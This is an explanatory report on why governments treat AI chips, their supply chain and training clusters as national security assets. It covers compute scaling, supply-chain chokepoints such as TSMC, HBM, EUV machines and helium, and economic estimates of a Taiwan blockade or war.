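# Securing AI Chips, Their Supply Chain and Training Clusters as National Security Assets

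## What AI compute is and why governments treat it as a security asset

Compute is the processing power available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is in data centers full of specialized processors called AI chips. A handful of companies design these chips, fewer can manufacture them, and much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. Since about 2022, governments have come to treat the chips, factories and data centers as matters of national security. They do so because they fear that they will lose their own supply, that a rival will get the chips, or that someone will destroy or break into the data centers. Governments restrict exports and pay for factories at home, and who should defend a data center has become a practical question since Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

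### From chip to cluster

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems use. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers together and adding up the results. The general-purpose processor in a laptop has a few powerful cores and works through such a job a little at a time, while an AI chip spreads it over thousands of small cores that work in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the speed-up at several orders of magnitude. The best-known AI chips are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers first developed GPUs for drawing images.

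Nvidia designs its chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Other firms supply the memory that sits beside the processor, and server makers such as Dell assemble the parts. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, describe the main stages of this industry as oligopolies. A factory for the newest chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and getting enough working chips out of it takes experience that money alone does not provide.

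A single chip is of little use for building a large model. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) takes as its baseline a typical layout of eight Nvidia H100 chips per server and four servers per cabinet. A training cluster consists of a large number of cabinets connected by fast networking so that they can work on one job. Cabinets draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling because air no longer cools them well enough. Many older data centers cannot host this equipment without major rebuilding.

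Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiply by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and that the largest in March 2026 had 690,000. The March 2026 figure is for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates that this site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

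### Training a model and running it

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets them. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next, and after each batch the software nudges every weight so that the next prediction will be slightly better. A standard approximation gives the cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

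Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, one of the largest totals Epoch AI has estimated. Clancy and Naugle put the speed of one H100 chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous peak rating. Even at that speed, one chip would have needed almost 4,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand chips would need about two weeks, and rather longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak.

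Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights without changing them. Each token takes roughly a third of the arithmetic it takes in training, but a popular model produces tokens around the clock for millions of people. Training needs many chips tightly linked for weeks or months, usually in one place, while an operator can spread inference over many smaller sites in several countries.

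A country that loses its training clusters can keep using today's models but falls behind on the next ones. If it loses the chips that run its models, the service stops at once. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

### The argument from compute to national power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the common account of what goes into an AI system: data, algorithms, compute and the skilled people who bring them together. Governments focus on compute partly because the best models have needed so much of it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on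 MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. With the other factors held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent correct to about 69 percent. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute than its competitors.

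Armed forces have also become customers of the commercial AI industry. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also signed, and they supply the computing on which the models run, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. By then the military had already used Anthropic's Claude models in the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the department's own AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. In October the Pentagon ordered a study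 of how commercial AI and cloud services could win approval to serve several military departments and defense intelligence organizations at once, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, object that the military largely rents all this. The Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use to select targets, belongs to the data company Palantir, though taxpayers funded its development. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a decision that Anthropic is fighting in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later conceded that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". In September he said that about 90 percent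 of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the press reports they cite on its trouble removing Anthropic's Claude date from March. Michael, however, has reason to call the move a success.

Either way, replacing one supplier of models took more than six months, even though rival suppliers were eager for the work and every data center was intact. A chip shortage would affect all the suppliers at once. The episode is weaker evidence about training clusters, because the military would first miss the ability to run models it already has. It is also an American case, and other armed forces may depend much less on commercial AI.

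The other reason governments focus on compute is that chips are easier to control than anything else on the list. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make control easier. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw enormous amounts of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can keep them from a buyer, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. Chips are also quantifiable, and several key steps in their supply chain depend on very few companies.

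These properties hold unevenly in practice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The tracking is detailed enough to show that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI could in future run on different types of hardware from today's, so excludability may not last.

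Clancy and Naugle take this argument furthest. They propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total computing capacity and the number of recent frontier models it can field. In their comparison with air power, training is like designing a new aircraft and inference is like flying it every day, and a country that can only buy aircraft will always depend on the seller. The comparison is useful, but they acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that AI becomes an instrument of national power. The comparison also breaks down for theft, because a thief can copy stolen model weights, unlike an aircraft, and run them on as many clusters as they can find.

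### Do better algorithms make chips matter less?

The main objection to treating compute as a security asset is that software keeps improving. If next year's methods can reach today's results with a fraction of the hardware, the chips a government guards lose their value.

There is plenty of evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. Shared algorithmic progress, or improvements available to the whole field, cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly gains of 4-fold to 8-fold from data on Meta's Llama models, though the error range for one estimate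 runs from no gain to 10-fold. Capabilities also spread quickly. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the leading one comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Hardware and software have contributed about equally to AI progress, if Epoch AI is right that frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. That rate comes to roughly 14-fold over the period Mertens and colleagues studied, compared with the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency they report. They put the growth in the top models' training compute at nearly 5,000-fold, in line with the usual view that compute has grown faster than efficiency. Their figure is too high because they use Meta's Llama 2 70B as their early frontier model, although OpenAI had released the far larger and stronger GPT-4 in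 March 2023. Compute still accounts for a very large part of the progress, but 80 to 90 percent looks too high.

More efficient training also helps whoever has more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the compute they already have. Suppose one country can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model and its rival can use 10²⁴. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the rival can build a model that used to take 10²⁵ operations, but the first country can build one that used to take 10²⁷, so it keeps its hundredfold lead.

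The advantage of having more compute may grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: adopting the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it is trained on. Both changes bring larger gains when a developer uses more compute. The result rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments, but if it holds, some of the progress credited to algorithms comes from having more chips.

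Cheaper models have not reduced demand for hardware so far. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Yet demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If that growth slows further, more of the progress in AI will have to come from better algorithms, and a lead in chips will matter less.

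Control over chips can delay a rival's progress toward a particular capability, but the access effect means the rival will eventually reach it. If the worry is that someone could build a model able to write a dangerous cyberweapon, it is little comfort that the leader has a better model. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialized systems, including military ones, may need so little compute that monitoring large clusters would never reveal them. The case for protecting compute is therefore strongest where large amounts are needed, as in training the very best models and running them on a scale that makes a difference to an economy or a war.

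### Denial, diversion and attack

Denial means that a country or its companies cannot get the chips or the computing they need, whether because of a war, an accident at a key factory or a decision by the supplier's government. China has faced this since October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. American planners fear instead an interruption in Taiwan, where advanced chip manufacturing is so concentrated that the Hoover Institution's *Securing the Future of Semiconductors* describes the global supply chain as vulnerable.

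Diversion occurs when the wrong party gets to use working chips. A dealer may resell lawfully exported chips to a prohibited customer, or that customer may rent remote access to them in a third country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is a strong hint rather than proof, because trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, but it does show that chips can go uncounted at a border even though they are countable in principle. Governments also disagree about whether a measure counts as protection, since Washington regards an American export ban as a guard against diversion and Beijing regards it as an act of denial.

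Attack covers harm to the clusters and their contents. Clancy and Naugle recount that on March 1, 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. An attacker can also tamper with chips before they arrive, sabotage the power and cooling, or break in and copy the model weights. The owner still has the weights after such a theft and may not find out for a long time that someone else has a copy.

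## Mapping the chip supply chain and its single points of failure

An AI accelerator passes through many firms in several countries before it is used, and a stoppage at one of them can hold up all the others. A country can therefore run short of AI chips even if no one withholds finished ones. This is most likely to happen at chokepoints, which are steps that few suppliers can perform and that customers cannot replace quickly. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, is a convenient example because most of its main suppliers are publicly known.

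### From design to installed server

Nvidia's engineers lay out the chip with electronic design automation software, which turns a description of what the circuits should do into the patterns that a factory prints. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German company, earn roughly three quarters of global revenue from this software. The US government restricted their sales to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, which showed that a government can cut off the supply very quickly. Customers who already have the software can usually keep using it for a while, but without updates or support.

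Nvidia's main American rivals in chip design are AMD and Broadcom, which helps companies such as Google design their own chips. Market shares by sales are misleading because Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for themselves. Purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, are a better guide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from about 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent in late 2025.

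A factory prints the processor's design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the surface. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best older machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. It gathers the flashes with mirrors because lenses would absorb them.

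Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. It depends on two German firms, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. A halt at ASML would stop chipmakers from expanding, though the machines they already own would run for years if they got spare parts and service. The memory maker SK Hynix ordered $7.9 billion of EUV machines in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Most of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

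The Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and Sumco make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese firms also supply the great majority of the light-sensitive coatings for EUV printing.

TSMC then fabricates the B300's processor. Its share of chip fabrication depends heavily on what is counted. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* gives an industry figure of 18 percent for Taiwan's share of the world's semiconductor production capacity, the same as South Korea's, but that includes simple chips like those in washing machines. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research put TSMC at 72 percent at the end of 2025. For the most advanced processes,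 Epoch AI puts its share at about 90 percent.

Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) also gives a figure of about 90 percent, but for the share of advanced logic chips made in Taiwan. TSMC's share and Taiwan's share will diverge as TSMC opens factories abroad. For the B300, 90 percent understates the dependence on TSMC, because Nvidia designed the chip for a TSMC process and no other foundry could make it without a redesign.

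Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for only about 12 percent of the advanced logic made in 2025, while phones, personal computers and networking equipment accounted for much of the rest. In a partial shortage, AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for capacity. This buffer is shrinking. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer and 4- and 5-nanometer lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometer process that many phone chips use.

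### Memory and packaging

The processor would sit idle much of the time if data reached it too slowly. HBM prevents this by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. SK Hynix earned more than half of HBM revenue in 2025.

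TSMC joins the memory to the processor using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging. TSMC places the two side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. Packaging was once the cheap last step of chipmaking, but ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the parts of a modern AI chip. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said he believed no other company was yet producing packages of TSMC's largest size in volume (张, *台积电法说会*). Wei has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's dependence on CoWoS supports his claim.

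The tightest point in the chain has shifted since 2024. From late 2024 to early 2025 it was packaging, and the four big American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from at most 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to at least 65,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites TrendForce figures indicating that the gap between demand and supply should shrink from about 20 percent to about 10 percent during 2026. It argues that the harder limit is now certification, meaning which suppliers have passed a chip designer's tests. However, TSMC still described demand for CoWoS as strong in October.

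Memory became the tightest constraint in the chip supply chain during 2025. Epoch AI reports that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are effectively sold out, that the shortage should last through 2027, and that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory now makes up 63 percent of component cost, compared with 13 to 14 percent for the processor.

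The shortage has spread well beyond AI. HBM is made in the same kind of factory as the ordinary memory in laptops and phones, but uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte. When memory makers switch production lines to HBM because it is more profitable, they make less ordinary memory. TrendForce found that makers of televisions and computers were buying chips early for fear of shortages, which tightened supply further. Hard drives are also in short supply, and Western Digital had sold all of its 2026 production by early that year.

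Server makers finally mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into cabinets with networking, power and cooling equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues name Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro among the brands, and Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec and Foxconn among the contract manufacturers. The four contract manufacturers are Taiwanese, but much of the assembly happens elsewhere, for example in Mexico. A server has thousands of components, so this step is the hardest to trace, and market share figures for it mean little. It is also the easiest to move, because several firms can do the work and none needs a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars.

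### Ranking the chokepoints

A high market share does not make a step dangerous by itself. If customers can switch within a month and have two months of stock, they barely notice the loss of a supplier. A simple estimate combines these things:

months of supply lost ≈ share lost × (months to replace it − months of stock)

Under the following assumptions, losing Taiwan's advanced factories would eliminate 18 months' supply of advanced chips. If 90 percent of supply stops, redesigning chips for another foundry takes 24 months, and chips already in production cover four of those months, the loss is 0.9 × (24 − 4) = 18 months. This is optimistic because it assumes that another foundry has spare capacity. The estimate ignores the price of inputs because a shortage of a cheap gas can stop a production line as completely as the lack of an expensive machine.

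The fourth consideration is whether, and how easily, a hostile state could interrupt the step. The table applies all four considerations to six inputs, with the most serious first. The replacement times are rough judgments, and companies rarely disclose their stocks.

| Input | Main supplier and share | Time to replace | Cushion | Could a hostile state interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of advanced-node output (Epoch AI) | Two years or more | 12 to 16 weeks of chips in production | Yes, China could, by blockade or war |
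| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all packaging of the CoWoS type | One to two years | About 8 weeks of chips in production | Yes, by the same blockade or war |
| HBM | SK Hynix, more than half of revenue | A year or more for a new product to pass a customer's tests | Very little, since all makers are sold out | Yes, by attacking South Korea or its shipping, and in part by a blockade of Taiwan |
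| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | A decade or more | Years, if spare parts keep coming | With difficulty, mainly by sabotage |
| Gallium | China, about 98% of primary production | Years for new refineries | Unknown | Yes, China can refuse export licenses |
| Helium | Qatar, about a third of world output | Months | Weeks, plus underground reserves | Yes, and Iran has done so |

Fabrication and packaging rank first because a blockade of Taiwan would stop both. Factories abroad would reduce that risk only if packaging moved with them. EUV machines are the most complete monopoly on the list but rank fourth, because installed machines would keep working if deliveries stopped and the Dutch government is friendly to most of ASML's customers. Gallium ranks low despite China's near-monopoly because the B300's processor is made of silicon. Servers need gallium mostly in power electronics and in the lasers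 that send data through optical cables, so a shortage would affect the networks around the chip before the chip itself.

### Minor inputs and Chinese minerals

Some inputs are so small that they seldom appear in national strategies. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes almost all of the insulating film used in the base under high-end processors. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine shut two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of older lithography machines. Much of their raw gas came from Russian steelworks. Chipmakers drew on their stocks, found other suppliers and learned to recycle neon, and South Korea started producing its own.

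China can interrupt supply by administrative decision. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed a license to sell gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it required licenses for seven rare-earth elements, including yttrium, which is used in the coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. In October 2025 it announced broader rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips.

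After a truce with Washington in November 2025, Beijing suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and the ban on gallium and germanium until November 27, 2026. The licensing rules of 2023 and April 2025 stayed in force, so Chinese officials could still delay a shipment by holding up its license application. The stricter measures were due to return on those November dates unless Beijing renewed the truce.

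Reduced mineral exports from China seem to have done little harm to chipmaking so far. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, yet TSMC's sales grew strongly in 2024. Taiwanese firms presumably bought elsewhere, used their stocks or needed less germanium than the trade figures suggested. A complete and lasting ban on several minerals at once would be harder to withstand, and new refineries are slow to build. Japan, for example, has spent about 15 years building a supply of rare earths outside China.

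The Nexperia dispute of 2025 stopped factories. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other basic parts that cost a few cents each. On September 30, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's main decisions because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Four days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 percent of its products to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. Within weeks, Honda halted a car factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of stoppages.

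China began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. By then the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, and the two halves of the company were still in dispute. The crisis affected carmakers rather than AI companies, but servers also contain many cheap power and switching parts. Other firms make nearly identical parts, but carmakers could not change suppliers immediately because they test and approve each part before using it.

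### What the Iran war did to helium and chip output

Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, as a by-product of natural gas at a single site, Ras Laffan. Iranian strikes shut the site around the start of March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped the helium already in the Gulf. Qatar later said the whole gas complex would need at least three years to return to full operation.

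Helium carries heat away from wafers without reacting with anything, and chip factories also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry other gases. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, told CBS News in *Helium is way more important than you might think* that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a chip factory use it. Neon could replace helium in some uses, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

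The countries with the most advanced factories were also among the most exposed. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier, as Hsiao found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Stocks of liquid helium keep for only about 45 days in their special containers, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. In March an industry consultant warned that an outage of more than two weeks could force gas distributors to spend months moving equipment and approving new suppliers.

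Chip production nevertheless held up. About ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. Sales also rise with prices, so TSMC could have lost a little output, but growth that large would be unlikely during a serious shortage. In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down, although Qatar's helium was still missing from the market.

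The formula above would have predicted a worse shortage. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). If replacement took four months and stocks lasted one and a half, South Korea should have lost 0.647 × (4 − 1.5), or about 1.6 months of helium. But chipmakers use only about a fifth of the world's helium, and it is such a small part of a chip's cost that they can pay almost any price for it. The spot price had tripled by October. Other users went short instead. One supplier offered a research laboratory at the University of Chicago half of what it had used the year before. Any ranking of chokepoints must therefore consider who else uses an input and whether chipmakers can outbid them. AI companies already buy nearly all HBM,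 so in a shortage there would be few other buyers for them to outbid.

The helium supply is still at risk. One of Polar's three suppliers has rationed its deliveries, and some distributors are drawing down reserves in underground salt caverns. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, and Hsiao argues in *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026) that the measure suggests China expects a long disruption. American exports have risen 70 percent since the war began, but most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming, and the US government sold the national reserve in 2024. Asian chipmakers have replaced much of their dependence on one site in Qatar with dependence on the Wyoming facility, which Iran is much less able to hit.

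### Where supplier maps go wrong

In April TSMC said that it bought from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stock, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Having several suppliers helps only if they get their helium from different places. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products control about two thirds of helium distribution, and a customer with contracts at all three could still be buying gas from the same plant. The Chicago laboratory found a backup supplier after its first one rationed it, but in September the backup warned that it was about to run out too.

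The supply of HBM also depends partly on Taiwan, even though two of its three suppliers are Korean and the other is American. SK Hynix has TSMC make the base layer of its newest generation, HBM4, and Micron produces much of its memory in Taiwan. A blockade of the island could therefore cut off part of the memory supply along with the processors.

Companies often do not know about links deeper in their supply chains. A manufacturer has contracts with its direct suppliers, who treat their own sources as trade secrets. Nexperia's customers knew they were buying from a Dutch company, but their invoices did not show that most of the parts passed through Dongguan. South Korea's trade ministry reportedly began investigating 14 chip materials and types of equipment that depend heavily on the Middle East only after the strikes on Qatar. These included bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits.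 South Korea got 90 percent of its bromine imports from Israel, another party to the war.

Public data cannot fill the gap. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold by dividing companies' revenue by estimated prices. Epoch's figures are good enough to show that memory is scarcer than logic, but they cover only the chip and its main components. Customs records cover inputs further down the chain, but only in broad categories. The 88 percent figure for Taiwan's dependence on Qatar, for example, covers rare gases as a group, so the figure for helium alone could be higher or lower. To map the chain better, a government needs suppliers to name both the company that sells each critical input and the plant it comes from.

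## Estimating the damage if Taiwan's chip factories stopped

Taiwan's chip factories are the most serious chokepoint in the ranking above. The harm from losing them would depend mainly on how long they stopped and whether they could restart. The factories might lose a few weeks of output in an earthquake. After a war, other countries might have to rebuild an industry that Taiwan took about 50 years to develop.

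### Four ways production could stop

Taiwanese chipmakers have often dealt with earthquakes and power failures. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake in September 1999 cut power to the factories in Hsinchu, and most needed a week or two to return to normal. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours. Factories usually have to scrap many half-finished wafers after a stoppage, so customers may not notice a gap in supply until weeks later. An earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan could be much worse. The economic estimates below are for a conflict with China, so they do not apply to a natural disaster.

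In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some back, perhaps in the name of a new customs authority. In a full blockade, its navy and air force would try to stop nearly everything. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely because it could lead to war without giving China control of the island (Insurance Journal, 2026). Finished chips are light and usually leave by air, so a partial quarantine might let many of them through. Fuel is a bigger weakness because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, burns natural gas for about half of its electricity and stores only around 11 days' worth of the gas. Bloomberg Economics thinks that if the factories sat idle for lack of supplies, exports could take months to restart after the blockade lifted.

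Hsinchu lies beside the beaches best suited to an amphibious landing, according to Mickle's February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Even if an invading army took the factories undamaged, it might be unable to use them. Cyberattacks could cut off water and power, and engineers might refuse to come to work.

Missiles or sabotage could also destroy the factories. Even in peacetime, a new one takes two to three years to build, according to TSMC's C.C. Wei (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). ASML makes only dozens of EUV machines a year for all its customers, so replacing the ones in Taiwan would take years even if the buildings were ready.

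### Why a captured factory would soon stop

Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that seizing TSMC would not let China make advanced chips, because the company depends on foreign equipment and components. ASML's engineers service its machines inside customers' plants, and the company reportedly told Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. Some of the light-sensitive coatings from Japan spoil within months. Parts wear out constantly, and the replacements and the software for diagnosing faults come largely from the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC's own engineers also adjust hundreds of production steps daily, and a new owner could not learn all these adjustments from manuals.

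A captured factory would also lose its best customers. Nvidia would be very unlikely to send its next design to a plant under Chinese control, and Bloomberg Economics suggests that the US might extend its export controls to Taiwan.

If China captured Taiwan's chip factories, it could make up for some of the loss of foreign support. It has experienced chip engineers and plenty of gallium, and it could strip some machines for parts to keep others going. Older production lines, which do not need EUV, would probably last longest. But SMIC, China's largest foundry, has had years to work around export controls and still has not matched TSMC. Chinese engineers probably could not keep the most advanced lines going for more than a few months. For Nvidia, a captured factory would be little better than a destroyed one, except that it might reopen after a political settlement.

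### What a stoppage would cost the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world GDP, and that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3 percent. The blockade estimate assumes that the world loses 62 percent of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for simpler ones, and that industries using those chips cut their output in proportion, because a car that lacks one chip cannot leave the factory. The war estimate also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips, that US-Chinese trade falls to zero, that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia, and that markets panic about as badly as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

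The 62 percent figure is much lower than the 90 percent that other sources give for Taiwan's share of advanced chips. The lower figure measures factory capacity, so it probably includes Intel's plants, which make Intel's own processors and could not quickly switch to making Nvidia's. The loss for AI companies would therefore be larger than Bloomberg's average.

Only part of the blockade's cost comes directly from missing chips. According to Insurance Journal, industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.3 percent of world output, coincidentally the same share as the total loss. If they cut production by 30 to 60 percent, the direct loss is between 1.6 and 3.2 percent of world output. The rest comes from knock-on losses at other firms, tariffs and falling markets. It is harder to predict because it depends on how governments and investors react.

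Other estimates cover different things. Mickle describes the findings of a confidential 2022 report that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that covers only the losses of industries that use chips. Magnier's *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war* reports a 2023 estimate for economic sanctions by the Group of 7.

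| Estimate | Event | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 (Insurance Journal) | US-China war over Taiwan | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP | Chips, trade, shipping and markets |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 (Insurance Journal) | Year-long blockade | 5.3% of world GDP | Chips, tariffs and a smaller market shock |
| McKinsey, 2022 (Mickle) | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of US output and 16% of China's | The two national economies |
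| Rhodium Group (Stimson Center) | Year-long blockade | About $1.6 trillion | Chip-using industries only |
| 2023 sanctions study (Magnier) | Full G7 sanctions on China | $3 trillion | Sanctions, whatever happens to the chips |

McKinsey's estimate of the damage to the United States, 11 percent, is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' 3.2 percent for a blockade. McKinsey also found that many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months, but Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks.

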